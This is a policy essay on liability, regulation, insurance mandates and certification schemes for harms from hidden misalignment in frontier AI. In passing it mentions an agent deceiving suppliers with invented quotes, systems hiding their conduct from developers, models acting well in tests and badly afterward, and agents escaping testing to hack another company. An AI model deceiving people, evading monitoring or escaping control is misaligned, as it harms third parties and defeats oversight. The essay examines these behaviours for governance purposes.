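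Weil also argues that regulators need much the same information as juries, and need it sooner. To decide how strict a safety rule should be, an agency must estimate, at least implicitly, how likely a catastrophe is. A jury setting punitive damages must do this too, but only after a particular system has failed and experts can explain how.

Weil expects detailed rules to add little. A developer that expects to pay for the harm would probably take the precautions that clearly justify their cost without being told to, and an agency would have to guess which of the others are worthwhile. He contrasts this with nuclear power, where regulators know how to make a plant safe. For frontier AI, he thinks the only rule sure to work would be a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability.

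The argument for relying on liability assumes that developers expect to pay for most of the harm they cause and that they estimate its probability about right. Neither assumption is safe when the flaw is hidden. A mandatory test is redundant for a developer that would have run it anyway, but it changes what the most optimistic of the five developers does. The lack of a known method for making these systems safe is a much stronger objection to detailed technical rules than to a regulator that can make companies investigate and can delay a release.

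Weil accepts some of the criticism. To restrain overconfident companies, he would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, so that a developer would have to convince a more cautious insurer, or investors with enough capital, before deploying one. He also thinks direct regulation may be justified for models that developers publish openly and for protecting models against hacking by foreign governments. Drawing on the record of cyber insurance, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that liability and insurance alone cannot ensure AI safety.

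### Shavell's four conditions

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that matter in choosing between courts and regulators: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for all the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

When a company understands its risks better than any official, it usually makes sense to charge it for the harm it causes and let it choose its own precautions. An AI developer knows more than a regulator about how it trained its model, what the tests found and what further safeguards would cost. But it may know no more than the regulator about a hidden flaw until someone funds the research to find it, which may take months. The developer has the model, the computing power and most of the experts, but a regulator can order every developer to search,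 compare the results, and warn all of them when one finds something. Liability is therefore a good way to make developers act on the risks they know about, but regulation may be needed to make them look for hidden flaws.

The case for regulation is stronger when the worst harm a company could cause exceeds its assets, because it could not pay full compensation. Hidden misalignment could cause harm of almost any size. The developer of the café's purchasing agent could easily compensate a few suppliers, but the same disposition in a system that helps run a power grid could bankrupt its developer. Ramakrishnan adds that a huge claim can make a company more reckless while the case is pending. A company that expects a judgment it cannot pay has little left to lose, so it may rush out a riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

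Regulation also has an advantage when those who cause harm are likely to escape suit. Hidden misalignment is close to the worst case, since many victims will never realize they have a claim. A regulator can demand incident reports and activity logs without waiting for a victim to come forward, and it can act on a pattern of small losses that no single victim would take to court. But if a system hides its conduct from its own developer, a regulator may not learn much from the logs either.

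Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone is harmed, while a regulator must check every company, including the safe ones. The difference is probably small for frontier AI, because one agency could monitor the handful of companies that develop it, and lawsuits would need expensive experts on both sides. Ramakrishnan warns that independent experts may be hard to find. Many people at the groups that test frontier models used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, and rely on them for access to the models. An agency would face the same difficulty when hiring.

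The case for regulating hidden misalignment is strong because the parties responsible may be unable to pay for the harm or may escape suit. Liability also loses much of its usual advantage in knowledge and administrative cost.

### What happens when both apply

Shavell (1984) found in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that neither liability nor regulation is always better, and that using both generally works best. Regulation falls short because officials lack perfect information, and liability falls short because some companies escape suit or cannot pay full damages.

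A simplified example shows how regulation and tort law can complement each other. Suppose a hidden flaw would do $10 billion of harm. One developer's system has a 2% chance of having the flaw, and four other developers' systems each have a 0.2% chance. Basic tests cost each developer $5 million and halve the chance. Deeper alignment research costs each another $18 million and halves the remaining chance. The basic tests are worth doing for all five developers. The deeper research is worth doing only for the riskier one, where it prevents $50 million of expected harm, compared with $5 million for each of the others.

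The regulator can't tell the developers apart, so it requires only the work that is worthwhile on average, which is the basic tests. Under liability, each developer expects to pay 40% of any harm it causes. The riskier developer then does both kinds of work, but the others do neither, because the basic tests would reduce each one's expected liability by only $4 million.

| Policy | Riskier developer | Each of the other four | Net benefit to society |
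|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only | Basic tests and deeper research | Nothing | $127 million |
| Regulation only | Basic tests | Basic tests | $115 million |
| Both | Basic tests and deeper research | Basic tests | $147 million |

This all depends on the riskier developer knowing that it is riskier. If it thinks its chance is 0.2%, like everyone else's, liability alone achieves nothing, and adding liability to regulation leaves the benefit at $115 million. Liability improves on regulation by using what companies know and officials don't. When a flaw is hidden from the company too, there is little such knowledge to use until somebody has searched for the flaw.

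### Reasons not to look

Liability may also discourage developers from looking for latent misalignment. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and victims would win 20% of the time, so the developer expects to pay $2 million. A thorough audit, and the partial repairs that follow, would halve the chance of harm. But the audit would also leave records that a jury could read as proof that the developer knew its system was dangerous. If victims then won 80% of the time, the developer would expect to pay $4 million, twice as much as before, even though its system had become safer.

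Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that negligence discourages developers from investigating and documenting risks, because a record of known risks helps to prove carelessness. They suggest that legislatures could require developers to do this work, treat it as evidence of reasonable care, or replace negligence with strict liability for some risks. Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote that article, went further in 2026 and called liability on its own "in certain respects perverse". Any rule that makes developers compensate victims gives them some reason not to look for or reveal problems. Strict liability reduces one such reason, since victims don't have to prove carelessness, but it adds another, because a developer that reveals its system caused an unexplained loss will owe damages even if it was careful.

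Ramakrishnan suggests changes that only legislatures could make. A developer that injured someone could owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers who had not hired such investigators could be personally liable. He doubts that these changes would be enough, because exposure to liability creates the problem. He concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate their risks, and must let independent firms or officials check that they do.

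Weil expects the opposite, that liability will make developers look for problems where no inspector would. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what developers expect to find. A developer has good reason to look for problems it can fix, but it may prefer not to have a record of ambiguous warnings that it can neither confirm nor fix. Research on hidden misalignment seems likely to produce many such warnings.

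### One flaw, several rules

In *Untangling AI Liability*, law professors Abraham and Sharkey argue that no single rule will work for AI, although most of this debate treats AI liability as a single choice. Over the centuries, tort law has moved from many specialized rules toward one general standard of care. Abraham and Sharkey think AI requires a move back toward varied rules, with negligence, products liability, strict liability or new legislation applying to different uses of AI and different kinds of harm. Treating all AI as a product, or all of it as a service, would usually be unworkable.

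They also worry less than many scholars about the opacity of AI systems. To decide whether a company behaved reasonably or a design was defective, a court need not know how the system reached its decision or what "state of mind" it had. But it may still need to know whether a better design was available, which is hard to determine if nobody understands the flaw.

Different rules make sense for a self-driving car and a chatbot, because each has a fairly definite use. Setting rules by use is harder for a general-purpose model, because one disposition can do harm in many settings. Suppose a tendency to deceive will probably cause $60 million of physical injury and $40 million of purely financial loss, and the developer is liable only for the injuries. Removing the tendency would prevent $100 million of harm but save the developer at most $60 million. Regulation could make up for weak liability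 in some settings, but only if officials knew where liability was weak.

### The Senate draft of September 2026

In September 2026, a group of US senators tried to combine regulation and tort law in one bill. The main negotiators were the Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the bill would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care", a term from negligence law, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks.

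Three days later, Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that the draft would also let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps and send auditors to test their products. An official could therefore assess a developer's care before anyone was injured, whereas a jury does so only afterwards. Rozen could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

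Neither of Rozen's reports mentions a right for injured people to sue under the new duty. A breach of the duty could still help them prove negligence, unless the override of state law also applied to tort claims.

The negotiators seem to have been thinking mainly about misuse. Cruz spoke of "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", and Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, wanted national laboratories to test whether models could enable cyberattacks or help develop weapons. Such tests measure what a model can do, but they would reveal much less about what it is disposed to do when nobody has asked it to do harm.

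The talks had stalled by September 29 without the two parties agreeing on a bill, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said the committee could not take one up until the "lame duck" session after the November election. President Trump had already suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. On October 7, the day Trahan released the CLAIM Act draft, Cantwell published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

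On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, not including the draft from Cruz and Klobuchar. The three are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from a bipartisan House group. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring approval before any advanced model is released, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The White House's task force on advanced AI has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

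## The case for compulsory insurance and public funds

An insurer has a stronger reason than an outside auditor to look for hidden flaws, because an insurer that misses one has to pay the victims, while an auditor may lose some reputation. Some scholars would therefore require the developers of the most advanced AI systems to buy insurance against the harm those systems cause. Cristian Trout, who has worked out this idea in the most detail, now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance. The research came before that job, and AIUC did not fund it, but the company would probably gain if lawmakers followed Trout's advice.

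### From an uncertain bill to a premium

In the earlier example, a developer with only $4 billion to lose turned down $30 million of alignment work that would have halved a 1% chance of $10 billion of harm. If the law required the developer to carry $10 billion of liability insurance, an insurer that agreed with the 1% estimate would have to charge about $100 million to break even. If the insurer cut the premium to match the lower risk after the alignment work, the developer would save $50 million in premiums, more than the $30 million cost of the work.

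A premium also corrects for managers' optimism. If they put the chance of harm at 0.1% and the insurer puts it at 1%, the company still has to pay the $100 million premium based on the insurer's estimate. It also pays now instead of after a lawsuit that may be ten years away. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) describes this as turning very uncertain later costs into very certain earlier ones. The law has to require companies to buy this insurance because a company gains little by insuring against debts it could never pay.

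Insurance can create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the accident. If the insurer can't tell whether alignment work made the system safer, it charges $100 million either way. The developer then saves nothing by doing the work, so it has less incentive to do it than if it had no insurance.

| Developer's situation | What the $30 million of alignment work saves it |
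|---|---|
| No insurance, $4 billion to lose | $20 million |
| $10 billion of cover, and the insurer can see what the work achieved | $50 million |
| $10 billion of cover, and the insurer can't see it | Nothing |
| $10 billion of cover, the insurer can see it, but claimants win only 40% of the time | $20 million |

The argument for compulsory insurance depends on what an insurer can find out. An insurer can ask for much more than a customer can. Before it covers a system, it can demand test results, send in its own engineers and insist on particular safeguards. It can also make the developer pay the first part of any loss, which leaves the developer with some reason to be careful.

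The last row of the table shows that insurance does nothing about weak claims. An insurer charges only for the claims it expects to pay, so if victims usually lose, premiums will be low and nobody will inspect very closely. A California working group on frontier AI suggested in 2025 that insurance could make companies bear their own costs even without liability, but the Institute for Law & AI published comments on the group's report (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025) warning that insurance probably won't work without liability behind it.

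### Nuclear power as a model

Trout would therefore also change the liability rules. Developers of frontier models would be liable for what Trout calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define these by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as biological weapons) or the target (such as a power grid).

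This liability would be strict. It would also be exclusive, meaning that victims could sue only the developer. Exclusivity saves legal costs and lets insurers commit all their money to one policy instead of spreading it over every company in the chain. But a deployer who ignored obvious warnings would face no claim. Trout responds that deployers can do less to prevent harm as systems become more autonomous.

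Finally, Trout would cap the liability. The cap would not reduce what companies pay in practice, because bankruptcy already limits that amount, and Trout would set the cap well above that limit and require insurance up to it. Trout doubts that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks they would build less instead.

The model for compulsory insurance and public funds is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed because utilities would not build nuclear plants without a limit on what an accident could cost them. After a severe release of radiation, plant owners must waive most of their legal defenses. In return, the Act limits their liability to the money available from private insurance and from payments by the whole industry. The amounts in this section come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance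 and Disaster Relief* (updated July 2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | A pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million |
| Industry payments | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Anything above that | Congress decides whether to provide more | No fixed amount |

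The first two layers total $15.5 billion, and a 5% surcharge on reactor owners can raise this to about $16.3 billion. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

The private insurance is cheap, averaging about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor in 2025. No accident has led to claims large enough to draw on the second layer of coverage. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

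Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because nuclear plant owners never face the full cost of the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service compares the cap with the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, in which three reactors released radiation and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

The industry layer would be harder to copy for AI. It raises $15 billion because 95 reactors share the cost. If five frontier developers had to raise the same amount, each would owe $3 billion, and a flaw that caused one developer's disaster might also be present in the other four developers' systems.

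### Charging for disasters that nobody could pay for

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a separate scheme in which the government insures risks too large for any private insurer, including human extinction. Developers would pay a fee for each training run that used more than a certain amount of computing power. If experts thought that a run of a given size had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster, the fee for that risk would be $200 million. Weil's punitive damages depend on the same kind of estimate, but under Trout's scheme every developer would pay in advance, whether or not a near miss had occurred. For extinction, only payment in advance can work, because neither developers nor governments would survive to pay afterward.

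An agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be and survey experts, including the developers, on how likely it is. To get honest answers, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. Experts earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The score for an answer is

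*log (share who gave the answer ÷ average share predicted)*

Suppose experts are asked whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1% chance of causing a particular disaster. They predict that 20% of the group will say yes, but 30% do. With base-2 logarithms, a "yes" scores about 0.58 points. A "no" loses about 0.19 points, because only 70% gave that answer when 80% were expected to.

This method rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who is worried about a disaster will expect more people to share the worry than an unworried expert will. Each expert should therefore expect their own answer to be more common than the group predicts, so each does best by telling the truth. The method works only if experts believe most of the others are being honest.

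Developers have a reason to lie because a low estimate lowers their fee. Trout suggests paying much larger rewards for honest answers, or ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Independent experts would make up most of the group, and developers that conspired would face heavy fines.

This approach has two problems when applied to hidden misalignment. The scoring rewards honest opinions, but if nobody has found the flaw, honest experts can only guess. The larger problem is that Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power. Two developers that train models of the same size would then pay roughly the same, even if one did far more alignment work. That work might lower everyone's fee at the next survey, but the quickest way for a developer to cut its own bill would be to train a smaller model. Trout makes the same criticism of the fees the government once charged nuclear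 plants, which depended on a plant's maximum power output and so rewarded nothing except building a smaller plant.

The scheme would fund safety research that every rival can copy, which liability alone does not. The government would use the fees to add to what developers give to safety projects, under a formula called Quadratic Financing. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions to a project and squares the total to get the amount the project receives. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million and no public money. If four developers give $1 million each, it gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. Projects that several rivals support get larger subsidies because they probably benefit all the rivals.

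In the earlier example, a $60 million project would save four companies $50 million each, but none of them would pay for it alone. Under this formula, the project gets the full $60 million if each company gives $3.75 million. If one company drops out, the total falls to about $34 million and the project fails, so each has a reason to contribute as long as it expects the others to. The rules would have to prevent companies from trading contributions to collect more public money, but with so few companies, such trades could be hard to distinguish from ordinary cooperation.

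### Making rivals pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed that if one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest. State guaranty funds already work like this when an insurance company fails.

Requiring developers to cover whatever harm the one at fault can't pay for gives each company a stake in its rivals' safety. Suppose four developers each have $4 billion, and each of their systems has a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of harm. If one system does that harm, its developer pays $4 billion and the other three owe $2 billion each. One of them could spend $30 million on research that would halve the risk in any system that used it. Using the research only in its own system would reduce the company's expected liability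 by $20 million. Sharing it with the other three would reduce that liability by another $30 million, because the company would be less likely to have to pay for harm from their systems. The total saving of $50 million exceeds the cost of the research, so the company has a financial reason to do the research and share it.

One objection is that companies will be more reckless if their rivals share the bill. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals would pay only after the company at fault had run out of money, so that company would lose no less than it does today. Friedman also accepts that the scheme has little effect if courts rarely hold anyone liable.

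Each company's share of the bill would depend on its risk, estimated from factors such as computing power, model size and revenue. None of these factors reflects a company's alignment work. The scheme therefore relies on companies to monitor one another, but a developer may not let a competitor examine its unreleased models closely enough to find a flaw that its own staff missed.

Nuclear power is a source of some evidence, because the industry layer of Price-Anderson, which Congress added in 1975, also makes every owner pay for one owner's accident. Trout points out that the owners did not set up an effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By then they had seen how an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

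### Do insurers reduce harm?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares moral hazard with what it calls the regulatory effect, the harm that insurers prevent by inspecting companies, setting conditions and paying for safety research. Insurance makes people safer overall only if the regulatory effect is larger. That can happen only where companies took too little care before they were insured, since an insurer can't improve on a company that already takes every worthwhile precaution.

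Trout thinks insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from rare, very large accidents that hurt people who aren't the company's customers. These people can't take their business elsewhere, and companies tend to ignore disasters that have never happened. Evidence from pollution insurance fits this view. Covering small, frequent spills seems to do little good and may make companies more careless, while covering large ones, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, seems to reduce harm.

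Whether insurers achieve this potential depends on how the law sets up the market, so Trout compares two kinds of mandate.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, mostly small | Named catastrophes |
| Amount | About $100 million, with exclusions | $2 billion or more, with no exclusions for the named risks |
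| Who may sell | Almost any insurer, including a company's own subsidiary | Highly rated insurers, excluding such subsidiaries |
| What Trout expects | Insurers sell cheap policies and wait for claims data | One specialized insurer studies the risk before anything goes wrong |

Trout prefers the narrow mandate. No ordinary insurer is likely to offer that much cover, so the developers would have to form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could make insurers form a joint pool like the one for nuclear risks. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, and it would have good reason to pay for research that helped all of them.

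A $2 billion policy would add little to what the largest developers could already pay. Its main effect would be to bring in an inspector with money at stake. The inspector's independence therefore matters, but the companies under inspection would own the mutual insurer. The nuclear industry's experience is encouraging. Its mutual insurer covers only owners who join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and once brought about the removal of a utility's chief executive. But the industry also had a strong federal regulator that could take away a plant's license.

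Nuclear insurers also seem to have judged the danger well. A 1981 study estimated from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of reactor operation. The government's estimate was once in 20,000 years, and the later record was much closer to the insurers' figure. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because premiums also include profit and a charge for uncertainty. An insurer that always overcharges will seem to have judged the risk well whenever the official estimate is too low.

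Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that more than 20 years of it did little to make customers more secure. Companies kept most attacks quiet, so insurers had poor data. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. Insurers judged a customer's security mainly by questionnaire, and brokers and customers resisted anything more intrusive. Most premiums therefore depended on the customer's revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security often paid no less.

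Insurers sometimes made it harder to learn from an attack. The lawyers they provided kept investigators' findings out of the records so that nobody could use them in court, which lowered the customer's liability without lowering the risk. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI, where there is even less agreement about which safeguards work. They prefer laws that require companies to report incidents, although they admit that regulators face many of the same difficulties.

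Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form, and they agree on some basic requirements, such as a second login step. AI should be easier to test than a nuclear plant, because an insurer can cheaply attack a live system to see how it fails. Trout also notes that cyber insurance is profitable, so insurers must be pricing the total risk about right even if they misjudge individual customers. Even crude premiums that rise with a company's size and sales would discourage it from expanding too fast.

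A premium based on sales makes a developer sell less of a flawed system but gives it no reason to fix the flaw, which is most of what matters for hidden misalignment. To reward a fix, the insurer has to recognize good alignment work, and inexpensive tests do little to expose a latent flaw. Trout observes that AI lacks the clever opponents who make cyber risk hard to predict, "at least where AI systems aren't scheming against their creators". A system that behaves well during the insurer's tests and badly afterward would be such an opponent.

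In Trout's own survey of past disasters, insurers did fairly well with dangers they knew about but couldn't measure precisely, and badly with dangers they hadn't thought of, such as the September 11 attacks and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. Misalignment is now a familiar idea, so a specialized insurer would at least charge something for it. But insurers also struggle with harm that appears many years after its cause, as with asbestos, because by then the responsible company may have changed insurers or gone out of business.

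On balance, compulsory insurance looks like a good way to make overconfident developers slow down and to pay victims. It would make developers do more alignment work only if insurers learned to judge that work better than they have judged cybersecurity.

### What insurers sell in 2026

Most business insurance policies don't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), so customers and insurers may dispute whether a claim is covered. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI, and *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (CSIS, 2026) cites an April report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to do so.

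Other companies, including AIUC, the start-ups Armilla and Testudo, and the large reinsurer Munich Re, sell policies written for AI, mainly to businesses that sell or use AI products. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe this cover as early and inconsistent. They think policies for AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. They don't expect ordinary policies to cover disasters such as the loss of control over an AI system. For those, they suggest a developers' mutual, special liability rules and government support.

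Two proposals from the past few months would prepare for that. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the government to make insurers estimate their losses from severe AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, calls for a mutual in which frontier developers would enforce common standards, review one another's incidents and pool their safety research. Dattani, like Trout, works for AIUC.

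Anthropic has told investors that an AI catastrophe could cost more than insurers are able to pay, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). If Congress passed Trout's narrow mandate now, developers would have nobody to buy the insurance from, so the law would also have to create an insurer.

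## The case against extending liability

Weil, van der Merwe and Trout disagree about the means, but all three want stricter legal rules for AI developers. Other scholars think extending liability would do more harm than good. Most of them accept that a careless developer should pay for an injury it causes, but they object to special rules that would make developers pay more often.

*Rethinking Robot Liability* (Henderson, 2026) argues against strict liability for every kind of AI harm. A single strict rule makes little sense for products whose risks differ as much as those of an AI-enabled treadmill and an AI demolition robot. Negligence and products liability law have handled new technologies before, and legislatures can write narrow statutes for activities that could cause a catastrophe. Henderson also finds no theory of tort law that would justify one set of rules for AI and another for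 everything else.

Weil's proposal covers only frontier systems, so the objection about treadmills does not apply to it, and a statute on catastrophic harm from frontier models would fit the narrow kind of law that Henderson allows. Rhode Island's bill partly avoids separate rules, since its test is whether the same conduct by a human would be a tort. Henderson's confidence in negligence is harder to share when a flaw is hidden, because the victim must still identify a precaution that the developer should have taken.

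### Unsettled norms and fifty states

Weil thinks uncertainty about AI is a reason to rely on liability, but Frazier (2025) concludes in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* that it is a reason not to. Safety practices are still changing, and nobody has settled what a reasonably prudent AI developer does. Judges without technical expertise could make early decisions that shape the technology in ways they never intended.

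Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, also has little trust in state legislatures. When he wrote, lawmakers were considering more than 1,000 AI bills, most of them in the states. Key terms such as "unreasonable risk" had no agreed meaning, and few independent auditors were qualified to check whether companies complied. Large laboratories have staff to deal with this, but a small one would have to pay lawyers to study each state's rules and might produce paperwork that made nothing safer. *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, predicts that such costs will leave AI in the hands of a few dominant companies. Frazier wants Congress to prevent the states from creating fifty different regimes.

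Weil replied a week later that Frazier had mixed up two kinds of law. New York's RAISE Act, one of Frazier's examples, requires developers to adopt written safety protocols, so if ten states required different protocols, a developer would have to write ten. Strict liability has no compliance rules that could vary, so a developer has the same reason in every state to make its systems safe enough to be worth the damages it may owe. Weil added that even negligence law is fairly uniform from state to state.

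States could still differ on how much a victim can recover and which companies count as developers, so a company would need lawyers to predict what it would owe. But it usually trains one model for the whole country, so these differences would mostly affect how strong its incentive is to prevent harm. Suppose a hidden flaw will cause $100 million of expected harm, spread evenly across the population, and $30 million of alignment work would halve it. If every state had strict liability and the developer could pay in full, the work would save it $50 million. If only states with a fifth of the population had strict liability, and victims elsewhere could prove nothing, the work would save it only $10 million, so the developer wouldn't do it. A patchwork may therefore do more harm by leaving liability too weak than by burdening developers. Weil accepts that there is a case for a federal liability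 rule, which could also be coordinated with insurance and testing requirements.

Strict liability would spare judges from deciding which safety practices are reasonable, although they would still have to decide whether the AI system caused the harm. Weil's answer is much weaker for punitive damages, because a jury needs more expertise to estimate the chance of a catastrophe than to decide whether a developer ran enough tests.

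The burden on small companies depends on whom the law covers. The Future of Life Institute's model bill applies only to frontier developers, which can afford lawyers. A strict rule for every company that adapts or deploys a model would be much harder on start-ups.

### When victims pay for their own protection

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that the argument for making companies pay without proof of negligence or a defect leaves out the price of liability insurance. Many tort scholars make this argument because they think claimants will rarely be able to prove either when the system is as opaque as an AI model, and they expect the company's insurance to spread the cost.

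Many victims already have insurance, such as health insurance, so the company's liability policy pays for injuries that another policy covers. Customers pay for both, through their own premiums and through higher prices. Strict liability can therefore make a product safer but leave its customers worse off, if the extra safety is worth less to them than the extra insurance costs.

Suppose each buyer of a household robot faces $10 a year of expected injuries, which health insurance covers. Nobody can prove negligence, so the manufacturer pays nothing. Strict liability makes the manufacturer more careful and cuts the expected injuries to $8 a year, which it must now pay in damages. Legal and administrative costs roughly double the bill to $16 per buyer, which the manufacturer adds to the price. Buyers receive $8 in damages and avoid $2 of injuries, so they pay $16 for benefits worth $10. Even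 $10 overstates the benefits, because the damages duplicate what health insurance already pays.

If strict liability cut the expected injuries to $4 instead, the price would rise by only $8, and buyers would still receive benefits worth $10. With these numbers, and ignoring the cost of precautions, strict liability helps buyers only if it cuts expected injuries by more than half.

If the robot injures passersby instead of its buyers, the passersby receive the damages and the extra safety, and the buyers pay the $16. Society still spends $8 on lawyers and administration to prevent $2 of injuries, which is a fair objection to the tort system, but strict liability no longer harms the people it is meant to protect. The higher price also deters buyers who value the robot at less than the danger it creates for other people.

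Hidden misalignment will probably hurt many people who never bought the system, such as the suppliers that the café's purchasing agent cheated. Most of them are unlikely to have insurance against an invented quote, so a developer's liability policy would duplicate little existing coverage. As AI spreads, more victims will also be customers of an AI company and will help pay for everyone's liability insurance. Geistfeld's argument will then become stronger for everyday injuries, but it doesn't apply to a catastrophe that neither kind of insurance could pay for.

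### Certification in return for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) proposes giving developers some protection from lawsuits if they agree to outside oversight. He compares AI to the telephone network and the electricity grid. A power company may owe damages if its badly maintained lines start a fire, but not if a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Ball thinks requiring harm to be foreseeable would do little to limit liability for AI, because people use intelligence in everything they do, so almost any harm would be foreseeable.

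Ball also worries about whom victims would sue. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up, ran on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If a company using Manus had injured someone, Anthropic would have been by far the easiest target for a lawsuit, however little it had contributed to the harm. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability made it hard for vaccine makers, day-care providers and even towns to find or afford insurance. Ball fears that a single bad ruling could set the American AI industry back by many months while it competes with China.

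Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license several private organizations to set safety standards. Developers could choose to join one of these organizations, which would audit them every year. A certified developer would be immune from tort suits over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The organization could revoke a developer's certificate, and the commission could revoke the organization's license.

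If the commission withdrew an organization's license, every developer that the organization had certified would lose its protection. Ball intends this to prevent a race to the bottom. If developers A and B both choose the same lenient organization and B's model causes a major accident, A could lose its protection, so both have a reason to avoid lenient organizations. Ball calls this a blunt instrument. A commission might hesitate to use it because it would punish careful developers along with careless ones.

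The proposal would weaken liability for hidden misalignment less than it first appears. Ball would protect developers only from suits over misuse, and would leave them liable when a model they are using themselves escapes and harms others. In April 2025 he imagined an OpenAI model breaking out of its testing environment and defrauding people, and said that OpenAI should probably be liable. OpenAI's agents did break out in July 2026, but they hacked another company rather than defrauding people.

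The outcome is less clear when a customer is using the system. The café owner did not misuse the purchasing agent by telling it to keep bills low, so the suppliers should still be able to sue the developer. But a certified developer would have an incentive to argue that the instruction was misuse, and courts would have to distinguish misuse from misalignment, which would be difficult when an agent took a careless instruction too literally.

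Ball had earlier suggested contracts as another way to allocate risk. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he imagined AI systems negotiating the terms for each use. Developers would accept more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital, and would gain protection from tort suits in return. The contracts could include compensation for third parties, who would have no say in the terms. Ball also conceded there that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to put such risks aside.

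### Who chooses the referee

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would choose and pay the organizations that certify them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and other issuers of securities could shop around for the credit-rating agency that would give them the best rating, which pressured the agencies to be lenient. Licensing the certifiers is meant to prevent this, but the government would need most of the expertise it was trying to hire in order to tell strict certifiers from lenient ones.

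Legal protection also weakens a developer's incentive to do more than the certifier requires. Suppose the certifier requires $5 million of safeguards, which prevent $20 million of expected harm, and another $10 million of safeguards would prevent a further $40 million. A developer liable for all the harm would pay for both sets of safeguards, but a developer with full protection would pay only for the required ones, because the others would not reduce its liability.

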